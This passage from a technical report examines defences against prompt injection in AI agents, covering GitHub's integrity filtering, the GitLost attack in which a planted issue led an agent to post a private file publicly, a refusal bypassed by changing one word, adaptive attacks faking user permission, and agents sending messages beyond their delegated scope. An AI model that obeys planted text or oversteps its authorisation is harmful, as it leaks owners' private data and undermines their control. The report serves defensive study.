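The workflow's developer chooses one of the first four as the minimum, and the gateway removes everything below it before the model sees the result. The gateway logs each removal with the author's name and the reason. In a public repository, the minimum is "approved" unless the developer changes it. GitHub recommends "approved" or "merged" for agents that change code and "unapproved" for agents that sort reports from the community. It suggests "none" for tasks such as spam detection, if a person reviews the output before anyone applies it.

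A text's level depends on who wrote it and what has happened to it since. A stranger's pull request starts near the bottom and rises to the top when a maintainer merges it. Merging, which maintainers already do as part of their normal work, therefore serves as an endorsement.

### How exceptions apply

Maintainers can raise or lower the level of a particular author or item. GitHub Next lists the order in which the gateway works out the result:

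1. The author's relationship to the repository sets the starting level.
2. If the author is on the project's trusted list, the level rises to "approved".
3. If the item has one of the project's approval labels, it rises to "approved".
4. If a maintainer has endorsed the item with a chosen emoji reaction, it rises to "approved".
5. If a maintainer has disapproved of it with a reaction, the level drops to a set cap, normally "none", despite steps 2 to 4.
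6. If the author is on the blocked list, the gateway removes the item regardless of everything else.

Steps 2 to 4 can only raise a level, so a merged commit keeps the level "merged". The project can also define refusal labels, which reduce an item to "none" and override both the trusted list and any approval label. If one maintainer adds an approval label and another adds a refusal label, the agent doesn't see the item.

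Suppose a public project sets the floor at "approved" and an agent fetches these five items:

| Item | Starting level | Exception | Final level | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A member's comment | Approved | None applies | Approved | Yes |
| A newcomer's issue | None | None applies | None | No |
| The same issue after a maintainer adds an approval label | None | Approval label | Approved | Yes |
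| A comment by a contractor on the trusted list | Unapproved | Trusted list | Approved | Yes |
| A comment by a blocked user | Any | Blocked list | Blocked | No |

The label applies to one issue and doesn't change the newcomer's standing, so their next issue will start at "none" again. The trusted list is broader, because everything the contractor writes after being added gets through without review. This saves work but allows more damage if someone takes over the contractor's account. GitHub Next acknowledges the same weakness for maintainers, whose comments would still count as approved if an attacker stole their accounts. Once the project notices that an account has been taken over, it can add the account to the blocked list.

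The exceptions do not apply to commands that a workflow runs before the agent starts. A second filter covers those commands, but it applies only the floor and the list of permitted repositories. If the project has blocked a member whose account was stolen, the member's comments can still reach those commands.

The approval label also applies to an issue, not to a particular version of its text. GitHub's documentation doesn't describe any step that removes the label if the author later edits the issue. Claude Code Action had a similar problem, since text could change between approval and reading, and Anthropic fixed it by making the action ignore text edited after the trigger. A cautious maintainer would check an issue's edit history before relying on an old label.

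### The rules behind the levels

GitHub Next built the levels on an established method called decentralized information flow control. The method gives every agent and every resource, such as an issue or a file, a secrecy label and an integrity label. Each label is a set of tags. For example, a file from a private repository has a secrecy tag that names the repository.

Write S(x) for the secrecy label of x and I(x) for its integrity label, where an agent's integrity label is the minimum it will accept. For an agent A and a resource R, the rules are:

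| Action | Secrecy condition | Integrity condition |
|---|---|---|
| A reads R | S(R) ⊆ S(A) | I(R) ⊇ I(A) |
| A writes to R | S(R) ⊇ S(A) | I(R) ⊆ I(A) |

The symbol ⊆ means that the set on the right contains every tag in the set on the left, and ⊇ means the reverse. So to read a private file, the agent must already have the file's secrecy tag, and the file must have every integrity tag in the agent's minimum.

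The levels fit these rules if each one includes the tags of the levels below it. "Approved" then stands for the set {none, unapproved, approved}, and an agent whose floor is "approved" has this set as its minimum. A merged commit has those three tags and one more, so the agent can read it. The newcomer's issue has only the tag "none", so the gateway removes it.

Both comparisons are reversed when an agent writes. An agent that carries a private repository's tag may write only to places that also carry that tag. A public issue has an empty secrecy label, so this agent could not comment there. The integrity condition prevents an agent that accepts unapproved text from writing to a resource that others treat as approved.

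GitHub Next splits the work between two components. Each data source has its own guard, which assigns the tags using concepts specific to that source, such as a GitHub collaborator or a merged commit. A reference monitor then compares the sets of tags without interpreting them. To add Jira, a developer would write a new guard and leave the monitor unchanged. GitHub Next notes that the FIDES project takes a similar approach to securing agents.

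However, the system GitHub Next describes enforced only part of this. Its gateway removed items that failed the integrity condition for reading. It also attached secrecy tags to private data and tracked them, but it did not stop the agent from writing that data somewhere public.

### Lockdown mode, a simpler filter

GitHub had introduced a cruder filter, called lockdown mode, in December 2025 for its MCP server, which developers can also use outside Agentic Workflows. In public repositories, lockdown mode hides text whose author lacks push access (permission to upload code). It resembles the optional filter that DevClass described after the GitHub demonstration earlier that year.

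According to GitHub, the server returns an error if the agent requests a single issue or pull request by someone without push access. If the agent requests comments or reviews, the server returns only those by people with push access. Private repositories are unaffected. The announcement doesn't mention the functions that list or search issues, which also return text that strangers wrote.

Lockdown mode is easy to understand, and a developer only has to turn it on. But the announcement describes no way to endorse a single issue. A maintainer who wanted an agent to fix a bug reported by a stranger would have to copy the report into a new issue or turn lockdown mode off. The two filters also have different thresholds. A collaborator who can manage labels but not change code counts as approved under integrity filtering, but lockdown mode excludes them.

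The filter has to look up each author's access, and a flaw disclosed in June 2026 could make it use the wrong person's credentials. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), when several people shared one running copy of the server over the web, the server created a single component for checking access and gave it the credentials of the first person to log in. It then used those credentials for everyone else's checks.

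This made the filter a confused deputy, because the answer to a second user's request could depend on what the first user was allowed to see. The flaw affected versions from 0.22.0 until GitHub fixed it in 1.1.2, and GitLab rates it as medium severity. It affected only people who had turned on lockdown mode for extra protection. A developer running a private copy for one person was not at risk.

### Safe outputs

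Integrity filtering limits what an agent reads, while a companion system called safe outputs limits what it writes. The agent runs in a job that has no permission to change anything on GitHub, so to post a comment, it submits a structured request, which the system stores. After the agent finishes, a separate job with write permission checks the stored requests and carries out those that pass.

The workflow's developer decides which kinds of change to allow and how many of each, such as one comment or up to three pull requests. The system also strips unwanted content from the text, such as links to unapproved sites. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October, restricts where changes can go. By default, a comment must go to the issue or pull request that started the run, and the agent can choose another only if the developer allows it.

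This is a form of privilege separation, and it would have prevented some of the damage in earlier incidents. An agent limited to adding labels can't open a pull request, whatever instructions a stranger puts in an issue. The specification also separates the memory that agents keep between runs by integrity level, so a run with a low integrity floor can't leave data for a run with a higher one. Cline's shared cache lacked that kind of separation.

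Before the write job starts, another AI agent checks the stored requests for leaked secrets and malicious code. GitHub's *Security Architecture* explains that this agent has no write access and can only pass or fail the run. It is less dependable than a fixed limit on the number of comments, because it is also a language model reading text that an attacker may have influenced.

The privileged job cannot determine whether a permitted comment is appropriate. GitHub's specification lists this as a remaining risk and recommends monitoring and periodic review. An agent allowed to post one comment can include anything it has read, unless a content check detects a problem.

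### GitLost: a private file in a public comment

On 6 July 2026, Noma Security published an attack that used this freedom. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow in a public repository that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories, including a private one.

The researchers filed an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive but included instructions for the agent. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched a file from the private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. The outcome resembled that of the 2025 demonstration against GitHub's MCP server, but this attack did not require anyone to ask an assistant a question.

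The attack did no harm, because Noma owned both repositories and the private file contained a short description of a test project. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the agent also posted a file from a public repository, and that a third repository had no such file. Noma called the flaw critical. Levi reports that the attack also worked with other triggers but gives no success rate.

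MCP Directory's *GitLost* quotes the workflow's settings from Noma's public repository, which makes it possible to see what each protection did.

| Setting | Value in Noma's workflow | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Declared permissions | Read code, issues and pull requests | The agent could not change the private repository |
| Access to other repositories | A broader token that Noma supplied | The agent could read the private file |
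| Integrity floor | Filled in when the workflow ran | By GitHub's documented default, "approved" in a public repository |
| Repositories the agent could read | Also filled in when the workflow ran | The documented default is all that the token can reach |
| Permitted output | A comment | The agent could post publicly |
| Secrecy labels that the output accepted | Any | Private data could go into the comment |

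These settings list Claude Opus 4.6 as the workflow's model, though Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the behaviour to Copilot. The settings don't give fixed values for the floor or the list of repositories, so they alone don't prove that the default floor applied during the test. But the agent's scope must have included a private repository, because it read one.

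According to GitHub's documentation in January 2026, lockdown mode turned on automatically in public repositories and prevented the token from accessing private ones. Noma's workflow ran in a public repository but still read a private file.

### Whether the triggering issue passed through the filter

The issue that starts a run can reach the agent in the prompt or in the results of the agent's calls through the gateway. An early job in GitHub's architecture cleans the text of the triggering event, and the workflow can then include that text in the prompt. The integrity filter works on the results of the gateway calls, so a floor of "approved" does not by itself keep a stranger's issue out of the prompt when that issue triggers the run.

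The cleaning removes control characters, converts HTML tags to harmless text and replaces addresses outside an approved list. It also stops the text from notifying other users. None of these steps depends on who wrote the issue. They would help against hidden text or a dangerous link, but a request for a file in ordinary words would pass through unchanged.

If the agent instead fetched the issue through the gateway, the author's standing would have mattered. But Noma tested on its own repositories, and an issue filed from the owner's account would have counted as approved. GitLost is therefore weak evidence that the filter gives strangers' text the wrong level. The more serious problem is that the architecture can let in the text most likely to come from a stranger without assigning it a level.

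The project's check on who started the run would not have helped either, because someone with a role in the project, or an automation acting for it, assigned the issue. As with Copilot in the Comment and Control attack, a trusted account started an agent on text that an untrusted person could have written.

Even a perfect filter on the issue's author would have left the private file readable, because GitHub counts everything in a private repository as approved or better. That makes sense for integrity, since only people the organisation has admitted can write there. But the most confidential text is then also among the most trusted, so the filter does not withhold it. GitHub Next states that integrity filtering cannot prevent leaks between repositories.

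Some protection depended on recognising the attack. Levi found that the model refused the request but carried it out after one word was changed. MCP Directory attributes the failure to the separate AI check on outputs, but Levi's description of a refusal fits the agent's own model better. Either way, the leaked comment got past the output check, if that check was running.

### A vulnerability or a careless setting

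Several developers objected that Noma had created the problem. GitHub's token for a workflow can't access other private repositories. GitHub explains that reading them requires a personal access token, which the workflow's owner must set up. Noma set one up and then let public issues start the agent. The critics also pointed out that GitHub's documentation already advised people to give an agent access to as few repositories as possible.

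The objection is right about how to avoid the leak. Either a token for the public repository alone or a list of permitted repositories that excluded the private one would have prevented it. But these restrictions would hinder teams that have good reasons to let their agents read several repositories, such as a team whose agent answers bug reports about a program and needs to read the code of a private library.

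In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi replies that an organisation grants the agent access across its repositories to give it useful context, while anyone on the internet can supply the text it reads. MCP Directory adds that a demonstration has to set up the conditions it tests, and suspects that many organisations already have a similarly broad token, though it has no figures.

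Both sides have a point, but GitHub could have done more than publish advice. Its gateway could detect that the file was private and that the comment would be public. The write rule that GitHub Next had described would have blocked the comment, because the agent would have carried the private repository's tag and the public issue would not. This would have worked even if no one recognised the issue as an attack.

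### What GitHub changed after GitLost

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing its report, and GitHub knew the report was coming. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub did not respond to questions from The Register. GitHub had not by then added Noma's proposed documentation note warning teams about sharing credentials between repositories. MCP Directory found no code fix, public statement or CVE.

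Callahan (2026) reports in *GitLost* that GitHub updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, but doesn't identify the page. This conflicts with The Next Web's account unless GitHub made the change later. Even with that change, a warning in the documentation doesn't prevent the agent from doing what it did in Noma's test.

GitHub appears to be working on the missing secrecy check. GitHub's *gh aw mcpg*, the July 2026 guide to the gateway, describes the gateway's policies as covering leaks of private data as well as integrity. A proposed change from the same month, GitHub's *[review] feat*, would let a workflow's developer explicitly allow data to flow from private to public places, which would be useful only if the system otherwise restricted that flow. The proposal was still open, so it shows what GitHub was considering, not what the gateway enforces.

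The gateway can already compare secrecy labels when an agent submits an output. According to the same guide, as GitHub publishes it, the labels that the output accepts depend on which repositories the agent may read:

| Repositories the agent may read | Secrecy labels the output accepts |
|---|---|
| All, or all public ones | Any |
| One named repository | The private label of that repository |
| All repositories of one owner | The private label of that owner |

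The first row matches the setting in Noma's workflow. With a scope of "all", the comparison can't block anything.

Naming the repositories would not necessarily solve the problem. If a developer listed the private repository because the agent needed to read it, the output would accept that repository's label too. The comparison would catch data from somewhere the agent was not supposed to read, but it would not account for who can see the comment. To enforce the write rule, the system would have to choose the accepted labels based on the destination, so a public issue would accept no private labels.

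In March, GitHub announced that it would add controls based on a repository's visibility and an author's role. The author controls exist and are on by default for public repositories. No published evidence confirms that GitHub also blocks private data from public outputs by default, so developers should still assume that an agent can publish whatever its token can read.

### What filtering costs a public project

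The default floor, "approved", filters out the reports that a triage agent most needs to read. Users report most of the bugs in a popular project, and many of those users have never contributed code. An agent that looks through open issues will miss their reports unless a maintainer endorses each one.

GitHub's *[integrity] DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) for 1 April counts 341 removals from lists of issues and 85 from searches in GitHub's own workflows, together about 97% of the total. Several scheduled triage workflows kept finding the same community issues and could not read them. The report warned that the count would keep growing every day until someone dealt with those issues. These figures count removals, so the same issue can be counted many times, and they don't show how many useful reports the agents missed.

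GitHub's *Example*, a guide for maintainers, recommends using two kinds of agent. A triage agent called Repo Assist has a lower floor, "unapproved", and may only add labels and post comments. Agents that change code keep the floor at "approved" or higher and work on what the triage stage passes to them. This lets a project respond to outside reports without allowing their authors to steer an agent that edits code.

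According to the guide, Repo Assist sees all incoming content, including content from untrusted users. But a floor of "unapproved" still excludes people with no earlier connection to the project, so this can be true only if a new issue reaches the agent through the trigger, outside the filter. Repo Assist can then answer a stranger's report when it arrives, but may not find the same report later when it searches for duplicates. To let the agent find it, a project has to lower the floor to "none", and the filter then excludes only blocked users. GitHub's AI Moderator runs at "none" because it has to read spam to moderate it.

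GitHub argues that the limits on output make the lower floor safe, since the system would reject any attempt by Repo Assist to open a pull request. This argument is good for unwanted code changes but weak for leaks, because Noma's agent could only post a comment and that was enough to leak private data. A triage agent therefore also needs a token that gives it no access to anything private.

GitHub Next's example of an approval label is "triaged", which a triage agent might well apply. If it could, a stranger might write an issue that persuades the agent to add the label, and the agents that change code would then treat the issue as approved. GitHub lets projects set a minimum standing for people whose emoji reactions count, but describes no similar check on who added a label. Maintainers should therefore reserve approval labels for people and prevent the triage agent from applying them.

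With that restriction, somebody has to read each outside report before the more powerful agents can use it. Adding an emoji reaction takes a second, but deciding whether an issue contains a planted instruction takes longer, and sorting through those issues was the job the project wanted to automate. The filter does reduce the cost of each run by shortening what the agent reads. Using GitHub's logs, a maintainer can also start with the strict default and lower the floor only if the agent is missing text it needs.

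### Private repositories

In a private repository, the filter removes almost nothing. GitHub sets no minimum level there by default, and setting one of "approved" removes only text by blocked users and items with a refusal label, because everything else qualifies. A minimum of "merged" would exclude colleagues' unmerged text, but that text includes every open bug report.

This treats everyone inside the organisation as equally trustworthy. The ServiceNow demonstration depended on a colleague who could file tickets but not read other people's. An outside contractor with access to one private GitHub repository would be in much the same position, and the contractor's issue would have the same level as the owner's. If an agent there could also read a second private repository, the contractor might use the agent to get files they don't have access to.

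Trusted bots raise a similar difficulty in public repositories. GitHub keeps a built-in list of them, which includes Copilot and Dependabot, and treats the text they post as approved. If one of them quotes a stranger's issue in a comment, the quoted words also count as approved, because the gateway checks who posted the comment and not where each sentence came from.

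## Marking authorship inside the prompt

GitHub's filter protects an agent by hiding strangers' text, but this also hides their bug reports. Another approach lets the model read everything and marks where each part came from. The model could then use Dana's ticket to diagnose the problem with her account while ignoring any instructions in it, but only if it treats each part according to its marked source.

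### Spotlighting

Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft introduced a family of marking methods in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Each method marks the untrusted text and adds a passage to the developer's instructions telling the model not to obey anything in the marked text. The table gives the methods' results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on document summarisation.

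| Method | Change to the untrusted text | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | None | 50–60% |
| Delimiting | Symbols mark the beginning and end | About half as many |
| Datamarking | A special character replaces every space | 3.1% |
| Encoding | Software converts the text to a code such as base64, which the model has to decode | 0.0% |

All 1,000 test documents contained a simple attack, an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. Hines and colleagues still advised against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the developer's symbols can use them too.

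Datamarking did not lower the model's scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding lowered GPT-3.5's scores badly, so encoding's perfect result may be partly due to the model's difficulty reading the documents. The researchers recommended encoding only for the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4.

Google later tried spotlighting on Gemini, inserting a special token after every eight characters of an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this mostly preserved the quality of summaries. It also reports that the method works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, which makes the model less likely to recognise it as an instruction. If so, spotlighting may do little to help the model identify who wrote the email.

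### Trained instruction hierarchies

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text, and the model is trained to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. The developer's system message usually ranks first, then the user's message, then the output of tools. The chat format already marks each message as system, user or tool.

Wallace and colleagues proposed the first trained version in 2024. They trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between the three levels, using example answers and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026). Ordinary training data has a similar effect. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that in most recorded chats the model obeys the system message, so a model that imitates them learns to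 trust that role.

Models now do very well on simple tests of this skill. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5's system card reports scores above 99% when only two levels conflict.

### Structured queries

StruQ (Chen et al., 2024) divides the prompt into one section for trusted instructions and another for untrusted data. Reserved tokens mark the boundaries, and training teaches the model to follow only the first section. Software can strip these tokens from untrusted text before the model sees it, whereas anyone can type spotlighting's delimiters.

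The two sections still reach the model as one sequence, so the separation depends on training. A later technique, instructional segment embeddings, strengthens the mark by adding a signal to every token's numerical representation that identifies its section, so the model doesn't have to track the last boundary.

### Many authors and few levels

A three-level hierarchy suits a chat between one person and one assistant better than a ticket thread. When Omar's assistant fetches a thread, Dana's complaint, a colleague's internal note and a manager's approval all arrive as tool output, so the hierarchy gives them the same rank. A model that ignores instructions at that rank can't act on the manager's approval, but one that follows them may also follow instructions in Dana's complaint.

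More levels would help with this example, but a ranking still cannot express most companies' permissions. Suppose a billing clerk may approve refunds, a system administrator may change server settings, and neither may do both. Neither should outrank the other in general. The company's permissions form a table of people and actions, and a hierarchy reduces that table to a single ranked list of people.

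A hierarchy also gives little guidance on requests that don't conflict. Under Bolliger and Jäger's definition, a model should follow both instructions when they are compatible. Suppose Omar asks for help with a ticket in which Dana asks the assistant to look up another customer's record. The assistant can do both, so ranking Omar above Dana does not by itself rule out her request.

### Models trained and tested on more levels

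Bolliger and Jäger trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on five levels: platform rules, the developer's prompt, settings for each user, the user's message, and data from tools. They gave each level its own delimiters and segment embedding. During training, the model compared a response that followed the higher level with one that followed the lower, and had to prefer the first by a margin. With k levels numbered from 0 at the top, the margin for a conflict between level i and a lower level j is:

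δ(i, j) = α(j − i)(k − 1 − i)

With α set to 0.3, the margin is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8 if tool data conflicts with a platform rule, but only 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 if it conflicts with the user's message. The formula therefore gives the smallest margin to the conflict between Omar's request and Dana's ticket.

Training raised the share of conflicts that the model resolved correctly from 24.5% to 83.8%, averaged over all ten pairs of levels. The 24.5% baseline exaggerates the gain because the untrained model had never seen the delimiters; it scored 66% on the same conflicts in plain text. The trained model was right 97.5% of the time when the top and bottom levels conflicted, but 71.9% of the time when neighbouring levels did. The study excludes agents that take real actions.

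Zhang and colleagues went further and tagged instructions with up to 12 privilege levels, which software could set anew for each prompt. Their benchmark has 853 tasks, and a model passes a task only if it follows every instruction that should take precedence. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7%; GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. Models can also fail through ordinary mistakes, but a controlled test isolated the effect of the levels. When the researchers went from 6 levels without conflicts to 12 levels with up to 11 conflicts, keeping the number of instructions that should take precedence fixed, accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

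None of these prompts contained an attack, and the models only had to compare numbers. When the researchers altered the numbers slightly but kept their order, 8% to 17% of results changed for five of the six models they tested. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4, whose score on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% at the highest reasoning setting.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on conflicting instructions with declared priorities. Even with only two priority levels, no model kept them in order in as many as 95% of usable replies. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models followed the first one in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. On a ticket page, an author could therefore gain influence because their text comes first, whatever their permissions. The models mentioned the conflict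 in fewer than 3% of replies, so a user would rarely learn that the assistant had dropped an instruction.

Muses-Bench is the test closest to a ticket thread. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models requests from several named people, all inside one user message. In one task, the model guards a resource such as a salary database and has a list of who may see it, but some people falsely claim permission. The privacy score measures how well the model protects restricted information, and the utility score measures how well it serves people entitled to an answer.

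| Model | Privacy score | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GLM-5.3 does fairly well at both protecting information and answering people who have a right to it. GPT-5.6 Sol protects almost everything but often fails to answer those people. Privacy protection also weakened in long conversations, with Claude Sonnet 5's score falling from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Access control results were similar whether the prompt identified speakers with ordinary words, a colon or XML tags, so a better label format is unlikely to fix the failures.

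Further training may help models resist lower-ranked instructions. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) added training examples in which two sources give instructions for entirely different tasks. Compared with earlier training data, this raised resistance by 18.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 10.5 for Gemma4-12B.

### How much weight models give a mark

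A mark could fail because the model doesn't detect it, or because the model detects it but gives it too little weight. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, separated these two cases by changing only whether a misleading statement's source was labeled trusted or untrusted. The statement lowered the models' support for the correct action by 2.08 on a log-odds scale when the source was labeled trusted, and by 1.10 when it was labeled untrusted. The models had detected the label, but the statement labeled untrusted still had about half the influence of the same statement labeled trusted.

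The two labels led to different actions in only 5.4% of cases, because each prompt also contained good evidence for the correct action. The models were open-weight and mostly of moderate size, so larger ones may behave differently.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role the model attributes to a piece of text. The classifiers learned from identical passages with different role tags, so they could not rely on wording. In real conversations, however, the model's internal activity followed the style of the text more than its tag. Text written in the style of a user registered as user text even when it was tagged as tool output.

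In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when this confusion was lowest and 70% when it was highest. For a related kind of attack, rewriting the text in a neutral style, without changing its argument, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. This is a serious problem for authorship marks because authors can still choose the style of their text when the platform controls the tag.

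### Attackers who adapt

Early tests of these defences used fixed sets of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defences against attackers who could adapt to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard collection but more than 95% of the adapted ones. For Meta SecAlign, a model that Meta trained to resist injection, the share that got through rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ failed in every case tested. Participants in a public contest also produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting.

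Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Someone who files a single ticket with a company has far fewer chances to learn what works. But human participants with limited information about the system still succeeded in every scenario the researchers tested.

Newer models have the same weakness. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes a test in which an attacking model revised its emails based on how an email assistant responded. The user had not authorised the assistant to send anything. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the assistant, 0.67% of the original emails led it to send a message, but the revised emails succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. The best revised emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 (63.3%), GPT-5.2 (89.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro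 (92.6%). The test counted any email the assistant sent, so these are not rates of data theft.

Most of the successful emails made it look as though the user had already given permission. Unlike email, a shared platform records which account posted each comment, so it could mark a supposed quotation from Omar as Dana's text. But Ye and colleagues' results suggest that how the quotation sounds might still sway the model.

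### The argument that agents will always be vulnerable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that the problem isn't limited to instructions hidden in data. They give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The claim of approval isn't an instruction, but whether the agent should pay depends on whether it is true. An agent that disregards all outside text will reject genuine approvals, while one that believes such claims will accept false ones.

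Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass. An attacker can misrepresent any of these, or describe them correctly and argue that the action is justified anyway.

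The proof considers two situations that look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has created the same appearance. Since the agent sees the same thing in both, it acts with the same probability p in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

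The title is stronger than the theorem. As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge, the proof doesn't show that such a pair of situations always exists, because that depends on what the agent can verify. The agent can tell the two situations apart by asking the user or checking a signed message. A shared platform can easily establish who wrote the text, which is also the information missing in Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's proof that no rule based only on the model's input can guarantee safety. But a login record can't show whether a manager really approved Dana's refund over the phone. The trade-off remains for such statements unless the agent can check them with someone.

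### Requests outside the delegated scope

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested agents when nobody was attacking them. In each of 300 conversations about email, code, projects or finance, a user authorised the agent to handle one kind of request from someone, without saying what was excluded. The agent then received a request outside that scope. In some runs, it had first seen up to ten legitimate requests that showed what the user had in mind.

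A second experiment used 100 email threads in which a colleague asked for two things at once. The user had authorised the first, an internal task such as updating a tracker, but not the second, a message to someone outside the organisation. The table shows how often each agent sent the unauthorised message.

| Model | Request outside the scope, no history | Same, with history | Unapproved outside message, no stated limit | Same, with the limit stated |
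|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | Not reported | Not reported | 65% | 12% |

In the first experiment, the agents still carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests, so history did not simply make them more cautious. In the second experiment, they seem to have treated the colleague's authority over one request as applying to the other.

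Naming the author would not have prevented these errors, because the agent also needed to know what that author could ask for. Stating that limit worked much better. A shared platform already records these limits as permissions, so its developers could add the relevant ones to the prompt. This is practical for one colleague and two actions but much harder for a long thread, where the model would have to match every author to every possible action.

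### Marks that no other code checks

Even accurate marks have no effect outside the model unless other software uses them. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, examined the source code of OpenClaw, the agent that the altered version of Cline installed. OpenClaw wraps outside content in markers with a unique identifier and adds a security warning. Maloyan and Namiot found that the markers and warning go only into the model's context, and that the code that runs after the model does not check them before an action.

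OpenClaw asks its owner to approve shell commands, but it decides when to ask based on the tool, not the origin of the data. In one of Maloyan and Namiot's scenarios, an outsider emails a tip about a daily health check, and the agent saves a summary that includes the outsider's web address. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the check. The agent schedules a job that reports to that address, and OpenClaw treats the job as the owner's own request without checking who supplied the address.

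Maloyan and Namiot traced the scenarios through the 27 April 2026 version of the code and have not yet measured how often such attacks succeed. They propose keeping a record of sources outside the model and checking it before any action with lasting or external effects. Developers had suggested similar protections to the OpenClaw project, which declined them.

Marks can also be missing, as they were for pull request descriptions on Azure DevOps. If only the model reads the marks, it may treat unmarked text as safe, and no later check will catch the mistake.

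### The case for using marks anyway

Supporters of marking can accept most of this and still recommend marking. Marks take little effort to add, and the model can keep reading every bug report and customer complaint. Marks also reduce the number of successful attacks, as Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge of such defences. Most real attackers are probably less persistent than Nasr and colleagues' contestants. The hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub were rare, and most of the models they tested ignored them.

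Marks added to the prompt are also easier to reverse than training, and training can have unwanted effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared SecAlign with the Llama model it was trained from. The user asked only for a summary of emails, but the emails claimed the assistant had permission to reply. SecAlign replied 88% of the time and the original model 54%. When asked to flag suspicious emails, SecAlign flagged 55% and the original model 90%. But neither model sent a message in response to the suspicious emails.

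Lowering an attack's success rate gives less protection when the attacker can try many times. Suppose marks reduce the chance that a planted instruction works to 1%. If an attacker files 100 tickets and each has an independent chance, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A company might accept that risk for an assistant that drafts replies for Omar to read, but not for one that can open any customer's record and post the answer itself.

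## CaMeL and FIDES: separating planning from reading untrusted text

Marking untrusted text protects an assistant only if its model doesn't follow instructions in the marked text. CaMeL and FIDES, two research systems from 2025, keep untrusted text away from the planning model and use ordinary code to check each action before it happens. Dana's ticket could then supply facts for Omar's reply, but no wording in it could add a step to the assistant's plan.

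GitLab suggests using one agent to read a merge request and another to post the analysis. This is a small example of the same idea, but the planner in CaMeL or FIDES can combine many tools.

### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison proposed the basic arrangement in 2023 and called it the Dual LLM pattern. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe its three parts:

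- The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and calls tools. It never sees untrusted text.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns an answer. It has no tools.
- The orchestrator, a program without a language model, stores each answer in a variable and tells the privileged model only the variable's name.

Suppose a user wants to send a file to an address that appears in a long document. The privileged model uses the quarantined model to find the address, gets back a variable name, and writes a call to the email function with that name as the recipient. The orchestrator fills in the real address when it makes the call.

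The privileged model never reads the document, so instructions planted there can't reach it. But a planted sentence can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the correctly planned call then sends the file to the attacker.

### How CaMeL runs a request

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL to control the values in a call as well as the choice of calls. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

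1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
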